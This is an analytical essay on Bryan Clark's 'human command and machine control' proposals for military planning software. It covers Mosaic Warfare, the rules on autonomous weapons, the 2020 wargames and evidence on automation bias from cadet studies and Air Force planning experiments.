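# Bryan Clark on human judgment and machine authority in military command

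## Who Bryan Clark is and the kind of war the proposals are meant for

Bryan Clark is an American defense analyst and retired Navy submariner who studies how armed forces could use artificial intelligence and unmanned vehicles. He is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, and directs its Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. Clark and several co-authors have proposed that people in military headquarters would set the strategy and tasks, and software would work out which units and tactics to use. They call this human command and machine control. The proposal concerns command and control (C2), the authority and processes a commander uses to direct forces. Writers who include communications call it C3.

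Clark served in submarines before moving to staff work. His biography on the Hudson Institute's *Bryan Clark* page lists service as both an enlisted sailor and an officer. At the unit where the Navy trains sailors in nuclear power, he held the posts of operations officer and chief engineer. He worked on the Navy headquarters staff from 2004 to 2011, continuing as a civilian after he left the uniformed Navy in 2008, and focused on modeling and simulation, strategic planning and institutional reform. He then became special assistant to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer. From 2013 to 2019 he was at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, where he led studies for several Pentagon offices, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

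DARPA also sponsored the study on which most of the argument rests, Clark, Patt and Schramm's *Mosaic Warfare* (2020). The study is named after a concept that DARPA's Strategic Technology Office had presented in 2017. Dan Patt had been deputy director of that office, and by 2020 was running a commercial robotics and AI company. So the people assessing the idea had close ties to those who thought of it. Clark, Patt and Schramm wrote that they did not mean to prove conclusively that the concept would give the United States a lasting advantage, and that doing so would take more research.

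### A few expensive units, within range

The case starts with Taiwan's closeness to China and the Baltic states' closeness to Russia, which let either power mass forces next to its objective and cover the approaches with long-range sensors and precision missiles on its own soil. It could then try to seize the objective before anyone else arrives. Washington had for years deterred weaker states, such as Iraq and North Korea, by threatening to reverse an invasion. Reversing a Chinese or Russian invasion would mean bringing in an army under missile fire, with some risk of nuclear war. US strategy therefore shifted toward stopping an attack while it happens, which requires forces already near the enemy.

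Clark and colleagues think the United States has built the wrong forces for this. Its ships, aircraft and ground formations mostly carry their own sensors, weapons and command equipment, which makes each one very capable and expensive. Because of the expense, the services have few of them and group them into carrier strike groups and brigade combat teams for protection. These large formations are easy to find, and they are poorly suited to answering a small provocation because sending one can escalate the dispute. In the 2020 budget, the Pentagon put more than $100 billion into buying crewed multi-mission ships and aircraft, about 20 times what it spent on developing and buying all smaller unmanned systems.

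Complicated machines also change slowly. While the United States spent about 30 years developing and buying the F-22 fighter, the Soviet and then the Russian military fielded six generations of the air defenses the plane was supposed to beat. The authors grant that the comparison is a little unfair because an air defense system has only one or two jobs to do, but that difference is why they want more American equipment to be built the same way.

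Clark and his co-authors also assume that in a serious war, jamming would often cut a headquarters off from much of its force. Chinese planners have a concept called System Destruction Warfare, in which they attack the key components of an opposing force and the links between them.

The complaint about hardware applies less now than it did in 2020. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, under which a planned Autonomous Warfare Command is to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. The command's mission includes quickly building cheap unmanned systems at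 scale. If those plans hold, the military will have the many small units, but who or what will direct them remains an open question.

### Beating the enemy's decisions

Most militaries plan to win by attrition, destroying enough of the enemy's forces that it cannot go on fighting. Clark and his colleagues propose an alternative, decision-centric warfare, which seeks victory by deciding faster and better than the enemy while confusing the enemy's own decisions. It relies on creating dilemmas, situations in which every option looks bad to the enemy. Ordinary combined-arms fighting already does this. For example, massing troops to stop a ground attack exposes them to aircraft, but scattering them for protection leaves them unable to stop the attack. Clark and his co-authors want to create many such dilemmas at once, faster than the enemy can regroup.

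They borrow the mechanism from John Boyd, a military theorist who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Commercial satellites and cheap sensors have made it nearly impossible to stop an enemy from observing. But it may still be possible to interfere with orienting, so that an enemy who sees every vessel on the water cannot tell which ones matter or what they are about to do. Attrition still has a role, because sinking ships is one way to create a dilemma, but the aim is to delay, deny or disrupt the enemy's operation.

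Network-Centric Warfare, an earlier American idea, also promised better decisions. Its advocates in the late 1990s pictured a theater commander with a clear view of a wide area and a working link to every unit in it. Clark and his co-authors expect jamming to take away both. They also think the Pentagon was wrong to choose a chain of command first and then try to build a network to fit it, since that network may be neither achievable nor affordable. They would instead let commanders control whichever forces they can reach at the time, so a unit that is too hard to contact drops out of that commander's force.

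Armed forces already use mission command when units lose contact with their superiors: subordinate leaders act on their own initiative within a superior's intent. Clark accepts the principle but doubts that it would work unaided with a force of many small parts, since a junior officer has no planning staff. An officer directing dozens of unmanned vehicles alone may decide badly or fall back on habit and on doctrine that the enemy has studied. Clark's proposed planning software is meant to do for the junior officer what a staff does for a general.

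### The optionality advantage

Mosaic Warfare is one version of this approach. It uses many small units that commanders can combine and recombine before and during an operation, under human command and machine control. Clark and colleagues suggest replacing a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several unmanned vessels. In the air, a single fighter acting as the command post for a group of missiles and drones could replace a section of fighters.

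They would not scrap the traditional force. Shifting 10 percent of projected procurement money from 2019 to 2035 would free about $200 billion, and the force they designed for their wargames used about half that amount. Large crewed ships would stay because they can remain at sea for long periods and because allies find a visible, predictable destroyer more reassuring than scattered small craft.

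Clark named the purpose of breaking up the force in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper he wrote alone for a 2021 symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The purpose is to gain an "optionality advantage," which a force has when it can carry out a larger and more varied set of courses of action than its opponent can. A course of action (COA) is a proposed plan stating which units do what, how and where. A side with more options can also act in ways that close off its opponent's options.

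An invented example shows how fast the options multiply. A commander has ten aircraft, each with its own sensor, crew and missile. There are ten ways to assign one task, and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to assign three tasks at once, with one aircraft on each. If the same capability is split into ten sensors, ten command posts and ten missile carriers, and any of them can work with any other, one task can go to any of 1,000 trios. Three simultaneous tasks can then be assigned in 720 × 720 × 720 ways, or about 373 million.

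Nearly all of those would be useless in practice, because the sensor is in the wrong place or the missile is too slow. The count also assumes that every radio can communicate with every other, and Clark and his co-authors concede that American equipment uses too many different standards for that. Small craft also carry less fuel and have nobody aboard to repair them. The useful options are those that would work and that the enemy would have to prepare for separately, and there is no simple formula for counting them. But the argument holds even if the count is much smaller, since a thousandth of 373 million is still far more than a staff can read through before the units have moved. Clark expects an overloaded staff to fall back on doctrine, as the lone junior officer does, and the country would then be using the more varied force it bought in predictable ways.

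The war in Ukraine offers some evidence for Clark's view of the management problem. Ukrainian forces field around 400 types of drone and use hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and CSIS judges that this force would be unmanageable without Delta, the battlefield software that ties it together. A strike by one small piloted drone still occupies three to six people. The war gives much less support to Clark's theory of victory, since drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and both armies use their masses of small units largely to destroy things.

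Clark partly answers this in the 2021 paper by limiting the claim. He says that when a government's survival is at stake, its leaders will probably turn to attrition, and the toughness and firepower of individual units may then matter as much as good decisions. Decision-centric warfare suits lesser confrontations, including "gray zone" coercion that stops short of open war. Hudson's summary of a video, *Bryan Clark on the Future of War and Preparing for Gray-Zone Operations*, describes the US military as over-prepared for high-intensity conflict and under-prepared for these tactics. The limit is sensible, but it may exclude a war over Taiwan, which the 2020 study uses as a leading example of what China might seize. A Chinese government losing that war might well think its survival was at stake.

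### The rules on autonomous weapons

If small units will operate out of contact with headquarters, someone has to decide beforehand what they may shoot at. People usually classify the options by the human's role. A person "in the loop" must approve each action, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a weapon can be autonomous even while a person supervises it.

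Such weapons are not new. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote the policy, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on ships, in an interview with Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). When too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch the gun to an algorithm that picks targets and fires at them. A missile that homes in on a radar the pilot has chosen counts as semi-autonomous, even though nobody controls it after launch.

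The policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers of these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Developers must test the weapons realistically, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for more input, though under jamming it may only be able to break off.

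Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed unmanned vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles could matter a good deal to a force made up largely of them.

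Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. Horowitz would look for the safeguard in the law of war and separate rules on the use of force, which in his account make a human responsible for each use of a weapon. He sees the directive as governing how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons.

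On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by about September 3, and reviewed every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, written after the order, still gives January 2023 as the date of the last revision. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text.

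Clark's scheme depends a good deal on how a new text defines a weapon. The 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and planning software seems to be one of these. CSIS wants to widen the definition to any agent, including command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would probably exclude software that proposes a plan and waits for a commander's approval, though it would include software that also sends the order. But CSIS would also cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include planning software whether or not a commander approves the plan.

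## How authority is divided between the commander and the software

Under human command and machine control, a commander first works out an overall approach to the operation, based on the strategy and on what superiors want done. Clark and colleagues leave this step to people. The commander then turns the approach into task orders and enters them into the planning software, called the machine-enabled control system. Each order specifies the task and its priority, timing, location and acceptable risk. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.

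Next, the software lists the units it can reach, keeping the list short enough for one person to manage. The commander decides which of them to offer for the tasks and can hold some back. The software queries each offered unit about what it could contribute, and the units "bid" by reporting their distance, capabilities and condition. The authors compare this to a ride-sharing app, which gives a trip to a nearby driver with a suitable car. In the simplified version they used for their wargames, the software filled the highest-priority task first.

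The software then simulates different combinations and returns one or more courses of action, each covering every task. The commander and any staff check these against the strategy and their superiors' guidance. That review limits how many tasks one commander can manage. If none of the plans is acceptable, the commander changes the task orders and runs the software again.

In the wargames, commanders could not write their own plans, because the authors thought they might fall back on familiar tactics. This ban may have applied only to the games, since the study also describes commanders revising plans in the early years of such a system.

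Once the commander approves a plan, the units carry it out largely on their own. If jamming cuts them off, they use their own sensors and predictions of what other units are doing to stay out of each other's way. They report when they have finished, when they cannot finish, and when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

### An invented example

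Jamming has cut off a lieutenant who commands a patrol ship. The lieutenant must get a tanker through a strait before dawn, and must also find and jam the coastal radar that guides the enemy's missile boats. The tanker has priority. The software can reach the patrol ship, two armed drone boats, a camera drone, a jamming drone and a helicopter, but not a friendly submarine. The lieutenant keeps the helicopter back for rescues and offers the software the other five units it can reach.

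The software returns three courses of action. They differ in how many drone boats run toward the coast to tempt the enemy into switching on the radar.

| Plan | Escort the tanker | Go after the radar | Tanker gets through | Radar jammed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA 1 | Patrol ship, two drone boats | Two aerial drones | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| COA 2 | Patrol ship, one drone boat | One drone boat, two aerial drones | 80% | 70% | 56% |
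| COA 3 | Patrol ship | Two drone boats, two aerial drones | 70% | 90% | 63% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which assumes that success at one task doesn't affect the other. That is probably wrong here, since a jammed radar makes the tanker safer. If the software ranks plans by the chance that both tasks succeed, COA 3 comes first. A lieutenant who cares mostly about the tanker would prefer COA 1.

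The lieutenant also knows that headquarters does not want the enemy to think a landing has begun, and armed boats racing toward a beach might look like one. The software could not account for this because nobody had put it in the task orders. So the lieutenant bars all vessels from going within 12 miles of the coast and reruns the software. In the new version of COA 2, the drone boat stays outside that line and the chance of jamming the radar falls to 60 percent. The lieutenant approves it and asks the units to report if the tanker stops or an enemy submarine appears.

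The lieutenant has made the decisions that the authors reserve for people, including which tasks matter more and which units to risk. But there are 32 ways to divide five units between two tasks, not counting different tactics. In the first round, the software rejected all but three of them and showed the lieutenant only those three.

### Where the software has to stop

Clark and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI. They want to use narrow AI, which predicts how an operation will turn out once a person has defined its tasks. General AI would decide which tasks to do, write its own task orders and approve the resulting plan. In their example, narrow AI estimates the chance of successfully jamming a radar, while general AI would decide that the radar needed jamming.

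Even the narrow job is hard. A detailed physics simulation can take minutes, but the decision has to come in seconds, so the authors would use machine learning to compare a proposed plan with past actions by the same force or similar ones. The most precise methods need a lot of data that closely matches the conditions in which the system will be used. Little such data exists for jamming air defense radars, and some of it may come from simulated radars. The authors suggest statistical methods that need less data, but the 60 percent figure the lieutenant relied on might still be based on a few practice runs.

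The distinction between narrow and general AI has become less useful since 2020. People normally use "general" to describe the range of things a system can do, whereas Clark and his coauthors define it by what a system is allowed to do. A general-purpose language model can now draft a task order about as readily as a course of action, and *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army has spent several years experimenting with generative AI in planning events and command exercises. Commanders can no longer count on the software being unable to choose the tasks, so someone has to forbid it from doing so.

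The authors would give the software more to do over time. At first it would provide decision support, while commanders scrutinized each recommendation and human staffs sent the orders. Later it could send the orders and manage their execution itself, but a commander would still set the tasks and select the plan. The authors expect this shift as users grow more confident in the results, and players in their wargames quickly accepted most of the proposals. Confidence seems a weak basis for the change, since it can grow even if the plans don't improve.

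Authority can also move down to the units. The central software could be simpler if small crewed units or unmanned vehicles had their own decision aids and could work out a complicated approach from a simple instruction. Clark and his coauthors compare this to a driver who knows the area and improvises a way around traffic without detailed directions from a navigation app.

### When command follows communications

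Under what Clark and his co-authors call context-centric C3, commanders control whichever forces they can communicate with. If jamming breaks up a large force, the software divides it into cells, each with its own commander and members who can still talk to each other. It keeps closely related tasks within one cell, because two commanders who cannot consult each other might pursue them in incompatible ways. The cells exchange data whenever they can and otherwise use sensors and models to predict what the others are doing.

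This gives the software a part in deciding who commands whom, which armed forces normally settle by rank and appointment. If a change in jamming moves two drone boats to a lieutenant, the lieutenant gains authority over them and another officer loses it. The study, however, treats this as matching forces to working radios.

The arrangement gives junior leaders more authority but also makes them more dependent on software. They make decisions that a distant senior officer would otherwise have made, and they do so with almost no staff and with units they may never have worked with. If the planning software fails, the lieutenant still has the units but may have no practical way to plan for all of them at once. In a 2025 thesis included in Air University's digest *Mission Command*, Brough McDonald argues that AI decision support can strengthen decentralized decision-making. The digest also warns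 that subordinates should not rely blindly on the machine's output.

### What the later work changed

Clark, Patt and Tim Walton returned to the command side of the idea in a 2021 Hudson report, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*. At a Hudson event on the same theme that March, Clark contrasted the search for more options with what he called forecast-centric planning. In remarks quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Optionality* (2021), he said the Pentagon had grown comfortable since the Cold War with choosing one course of action, giving it the resources it needs and sending the rest elsewhere. This is efficient but requires planners to predict the future fairly well.

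The software therefore has to account for what a commander will still be able to do after a plan has run. In *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, Clark and Patt (2021) asked for tools that estimate this. JADC2, or Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's effort to link decision-making across its forces on land, at sea, in the air and beyond. They thought its planners were repeating the mistake of Network-Centric Warfare by trying to connect every sensor to every weapon across a whole theater. In slides from the same year, Walton accepts that keeping options open sacrifices some efficiency. Someone then has to decide how much immediate success to give up for later flexibility. If programmers build that trade-off into the ranking of plans, they make a choice that seems to belong to the commander.

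A second commentary, *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, gives junior officers a larger role. In it, Clark and Patt say that mission command should stop being a fallback and become the military's main way of working. A distant headquarters has to choose several steps ahead in case the link breaks, while an officer on the spot can wait for better information. The US Army's definition of mission command, which War on the Rocks cites, bases a subordinate's freedom on factors including competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. Clark and Patt add the quality of the software, saying that field commanders will be able to act more independently as it improves.

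Clark and Patt also changed their account of how the software finds plans. The 2020 study suggested that it could try every possible combination, and one of Walton's slides still calls for a scheme that assesses the "entire option space." Clark and Patt think building every plan from scratch would probably be infeasible when circumstances keep changing and several objectives compete. Their software could instead start from "playbooks" of courses of action used in earlier real or simulated operations and adapt one to the mission.

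That is more practical, but it partly conflicts with the 2021 paper Clark wrote alone, in which he wants tools that can go beyond previous engagements and doctrine to surprise the enemy. Simulated operations could help, since they might add plays to the playbook that nobody has tried in war. Still, a commander who sees three variations on an old plan has much less choice than the 2020 study seemed to offer.

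Clark's solo paper also gives software a role in planning a longer fight. A commander might open with many feints and probes, use what they reveal to attack the main targets, and finish with unexpected moves against whatever is left. Clark wants a tool that helps the commander consider such a series against a range of enemy responses. The commander would still choose, but arranging battles into a campaign is close to the work that the 2020 study would leave to people.

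### Whether choosing a plan is still commanding

According to NDU Press (2024), US doctrine defines command as the art of motivating and directing people and organizations to accomplish missions, and control as managing and directing forces in line with the commander's authority. In the same passage, "control is inherent in command," so a clean split between human command and machine control looks doubtful. But commanders have always delegated much of control to other people. A general seldom writes the plan, and commonly chooses among a few options that a staff has prepared.

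A general can ask a staff officer what the staff left out, or order a plan that nobody has proposed, but the players in the 2020 wargames could only change their orders and see what the software returned. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander sees and prioritize certain targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, reject the assumption that such tools preserve human judgment just because they only shape a decision and leave someone else to carry it out.

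Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that human approval comes far too late if a person first becomes involved when asked to authorize a particular AI strike. Clark's scheme of human command and machine control does better against this objection, because the commander sets the tasks, the acceptable risk and the available units before the software proposes anything.

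In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson argues more broadly against the whole division of authority. Like Clark's group, he starts from Boyd's decision loop, and he emphasizes orienting, in which people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of a situation. He argues that AI cannot reliably or safely complement human commanders in orienting, let alone replace them, because war is full of situations with no close precedent and an enemy will try to change whatever rules the software has learned. He accepts that AI can speed up standardized work such as logistics.

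Clark proposes, roughly, that machines predict and people judge. Johnson expects that boundary to blur, because people under stress and short of time tend to defer to machines, and software that selects and interprets their information has already influenced their judgment. He asks how much more human agency there is in such a decision than in one a machine makes alone. He also doesn't think confining AI to tactics would help, because small tactical decisions can have large political effects, as the boats heading for the beach could have had.

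Johnson also fears for the chain of command. While fighting, junior leaders would have to judge whether the software's predictions were reliable and ethically acceptable, and whether it needed adjusting. Johnson thinks this is probably too much to ask. Senior officers with a better view of the battlefield would be tempted to direct small units from afar, and young officers would get less practice for when the link fails. Context-centric C3 would prevent that interference during jamming, but generals would have to restrain themselves when the radios work.

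Clark and colleagues say that commanders in current operations often spend most of their time working out how to attack specific targets. Software would take over much of that and free them for operational art, the work of arranging military actions to serve the strategy. Changing the task orders and rerunning the software would be part of this work, because it makes commanders think about what they want done.

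Johnson wrote about narrow systems trained on fixed data, so his doubts about how they would handle new situations apply less to the general-purpose models that armies are now trying out. But his worry about the blurred boundary applies more as the software improves, because a commander who is usually offered good plans has less reason to examine the next one. The answer from Clark's group works best when a commander can see the important consideration in the plan and put it into a task order. The lieutenant noticed the boats because the plan showed them heading for the coast, but might have missed a problem buried in the tactics of a single drone.

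Officers learn operational art partly by working out tactics themselves, so commanders who have always left that to software may be worse at judging its proposals. Letting them reject every proposal and write their own plan, in real operations as well as in training, would help. This would take time, and a junior officer without a staff might not manage it during a fight. But commanders who can never write their own plan decide only the aims of an operation and can only veto the methods the software proposes.

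## Whether commanders can trust and check machine-made plans

The idea that commanders would accept plans from software rests largely on three wargames that Clark and colleagues ran for their 2020 study. All three were set around 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow. In the second, the task force confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies. In the third and hardest, the goal was to weaken a network of radars, missiles and aircraft in Tanzania and Kenya, with enemy ships and submarines offshore.

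Two teams played each scenario with forces of roughly equal overall strength. The traditional team planned much as a headquarters does today. The Mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells, each with a third of the small units and a simplified stand-in for the planning software. Each turn, the stand-in offered three courses of action. The enemy followed a script that the organizers could adjust. The model that scored the moves always gave the same result for the same choices, so the organizers could later replay a turn to see where another choice would have led.

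In the third game, the Mosaic team reached its objectives after two of the three phases, while the traditional team never did. The Mosaic team lost more units, but they cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's losses. The Mosaic team also had more people, and the authors assumed that the necessary AI, autonomous vehicles, communications and logistics would all work. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether real software would win battles. The games are more useful as evidence of how people behave when they are given a plan made by software.

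### Quick acceptance

The players quickly accepted most of the proposals, which they considered "85 percent solutions", and spent their time adjusting them. This made their planning faster and more consistent than the traditional team's. They also experimented with the inputs, for example by raising the estimate of the enemy's strength to see how the plans changed. The authors think this helped players understand and trust the tool. Varying the inputs is a reasonable way to test whether software responds sensibly, but it can't expose a mistake that affects every version of the plan, such as a wrong figure for a radar's range.

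To choose among the three plans, players relied on a "figure of merit," a single unitless number that combined the force's expected effectiveness with how well the plan met the commander's criteria. The authors say it was not a true measure of capability, but players focused on it anyway. In the earlier example of the lieutenant, such a score could have hidden the extra danger that COA 3 posed to the tanker.

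The authors acknowledge that players tended to accept the stand-in's proposals "without significant question or analysis" because it had none of the modeling a real system would need and described the units very crudely. They also write that players often questioned plans with novel combinations of units. Both could be true if players examined the unusual plans and accepted the ordinary-looking ones, but an ordinary-looking plan can be wrong too. The games tested whether people would accept the software's plans, which is easier to show than whether they could tell a good plan from a bad one.

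### What players wanted explained

Some players asked how a plan would work, but the stand-in could not tell them. They wanted to know which communications links the plan needed and whether the software predicted that those links would hold. They also wanted a picture of the whole maneuver and some indication of how much each unit contributed. Commanders who couldn't see why a unit was in the plan were inclined to take it out and use it elsewhere.

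Clark and his co-authors call explanation an essential feature of such software, partly because it is hard to trace a machine-learning prediction back to the data behind it. But the explanations that players asked for mostly describe the plan, and give a commander much less help in deciding whether to believe the prediction. For example, a map could show how two drones will jam a radar without showing how reliable the estimated chance of success is. To check that estimate, the commander would need to know where the data came from, how old it is and how often similar predictions have turned out right.

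### The "I believe" button

Clark described the same readiness to accept plans as a danger in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026), a podcast recorded four days into the US-Israeli war on Iran. He said that teams in "our wargaming" eventually press the "I believe" button, accepting whatever the AI recommends because the situation is too complex and time is running out. He distinguished planning software from autonomous weapons and argued that an unverified plan cancels out the safeguards in the weapon. If the plan names the wrong building, for example, a missile that reliably follows its orders will hit the wrong building.

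Clark did not say which games he meant, which may have been the 2020 series or later ones. The 2020 study treated quick acceptance mainly as good news, while he now treats it as a failure. He seems to have changed his judgment of this behavior more than his description of it, since the study already acknowledged that players asked few questions.

He gives a different reason for it, though. In 2020, he and his co-authors blamed the crude stand-in, which better modeling could fix. In 2026, he blamed complexity and lack of time, which better modeling would do little to fix. Decision-centric warfare is supposed to overwhelm the enemy's commanders with many fast, simultaneous actions. It could easily overwhelm American commanders too, making them more dependent on the software while leaving them less able to check it.

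Clark still sees a use for AI in planning. In the same discussion, he called the Pentagon's Maven targeting system clunky and said that some kind of AI tool was almost essential for using it quickly enough. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the same dilemma, in which systems that lighten people's mental load also tempt them to hand over their judgment. Clark offered no remedy on the podcast, but two of the other guests did.

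### Whether training is enough

Michael Horowitz replied that Clark was describing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. He said that training and standard procedures can correct it, and that it was good for the problem to show up in wargames, where people can learn from it. He added that a study he was working on had found West Point cadets much less prone to automation bias than the public.

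For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to identify a target, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same exercise. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely than the other group's did. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an automation-bias error and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

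Horowitz credited military training for the difference, but he and his co-authors say in the paper that they cannot prove this. The public sample came from nine countries, so nationality could explain some of the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The exercise was also much easier than checking a battle plan. It took a median of 12 minutes and had a right answer, whereas Clark's players deferred to the software when the situation became too complicated to follow. But it may be worth copying the experiment's requirement that cadets commit to an answer before seeing the advice, since the players in the 2020 games had no plan of their own to compare with the software's. A commander could at least write down the main danger and the units that seem most useful before opening the proposals.

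Training also has to counter the effects of reliable software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. To see one way this could happen, suppose 3 plans in every 100 have a serious flaw, and a careful commander catches 2 of them but also wrongly rejects a tenth of the good plans. The commander would make about ten mistaken rejections for every two correct ones, and would learn that doubting the software is usually a waste of time. If half the plans were flawed and the commander's error rates stayed the same, the commander would reject about 33 bad plans and 5 good ones in every 100, and doubt would seem worthwhile.

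This is a problem for Clark and his co-authors' 2020 proposal to let the software do more as users grow confident in it. Users' confidence may be justified on average, but it would also make them less likely to do the checks that are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said on the podcast that the Army and Navy taught their crews opposite habits, even though the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are similar air-defense systems. Early Patriot training documents more or less told soldiers to switch the system on and leave it alone because it was smarter than they were. The Navy told sailors that any mistake would be entirely their fault.

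Both approaches ended in disaster. Patriot crews did not intervene when the system fired on friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, when it disbelieved correct information from Aegis and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude from the comparison that training, doctrine and certification can build a bias into a whole organization, that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, and that people under stress are especially likely to make mistakes.

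Training has to teach commanders which plans deserve doubt, so they need practice with both good and bad ones. If it only made them suspicious, they might reject unfamiliar plans, which Clark values because the enemy will not expect them.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has been testing planning tools in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, in mid-2025, six company teams and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need 50 minutes to review the roughly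 300 solutions to a single problem, so the software would have to discard nearly all of them first.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described the test results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to do what took people 16 minutes, but not all of its plans would have worked. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather. An experienced weapons officer would probably notice that, but a lieutenant with no staff might not.

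In the third experiment, in September 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), an Air Force account, reports that the best tools' plans were 97 percent viable and tactically valid, and that the AI systems could generate plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans passed. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington 2026) adds that the 97 percent came from a single company, which had cleaned up and translated the data before giving it to its software. A headquarters in combat would have little time for that. People also entered the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully handle them, so the score is not evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one with the clouds.

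"Viable" is also a fairly low bar, since it means that a plan could work with the fuel, forces and other resources available. The lieutenant's first plan, with armed boats racing toward the beach, might have been viable and still given the enemy the wrong idea. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the experiment, called some of the results about 80 percent solutions and a good starting point. She was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools as she used them.

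Her trust may well have been deserved, but people can't reliably learn when to trust a system from experience alone. In their 2024 report, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe research in which drivers who learned about a driver-assistance system only by using it could start to misuse or misunderstand it after a few trips.

The human score of 48 percent also raises doubts about human checking, because people whose own plans failed about half the time might not be good judges of the machine's. However, spotting a flaw in a plan is often easier than writing a plan without flaws. Clark's scheme depends on the share of bad machine plans that people catch, but the published scores only compare the plans that people and machines produced. A later experiment came closer to real command by giving crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space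 Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for it.

Air Force officers say that a human will always make the final decision, but how much work the human does before that can vary widely. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, says that a person in the loop helps to create the decision. A person on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted, prioritized and sequenced, and then makes some final decisions. Under the more common definition, anyone who must approve each action is in the loop, however little they did beforehand. The commander Clark describes sets the priorities and then chooses among finished plans, a role somewhere between Ohlund's two categories.

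Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely keeping the part that coordinates it and answers for it. They warn that cutting too many people leaves fewer to take over when something goes wrong. Their approach might work well for a general, but Clark's scheme relies on very junior leaders who would have almost no staff to keep.

### Maven and the Minab strike

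The US military already uses AI to speed up targeting. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. According to the paper on West Point cadets, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before 2026 to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff has fewer chances to notice a mistake, though most of those 2,000 were presumably not there to check targets.

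Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran war. This does not mean Claude chose the targets. Probasco pointed out on the ChinaTalk podcast that some of what Maven does is move data around without any AI, and that language models are good at dull jobs such as writing a command's daily report.

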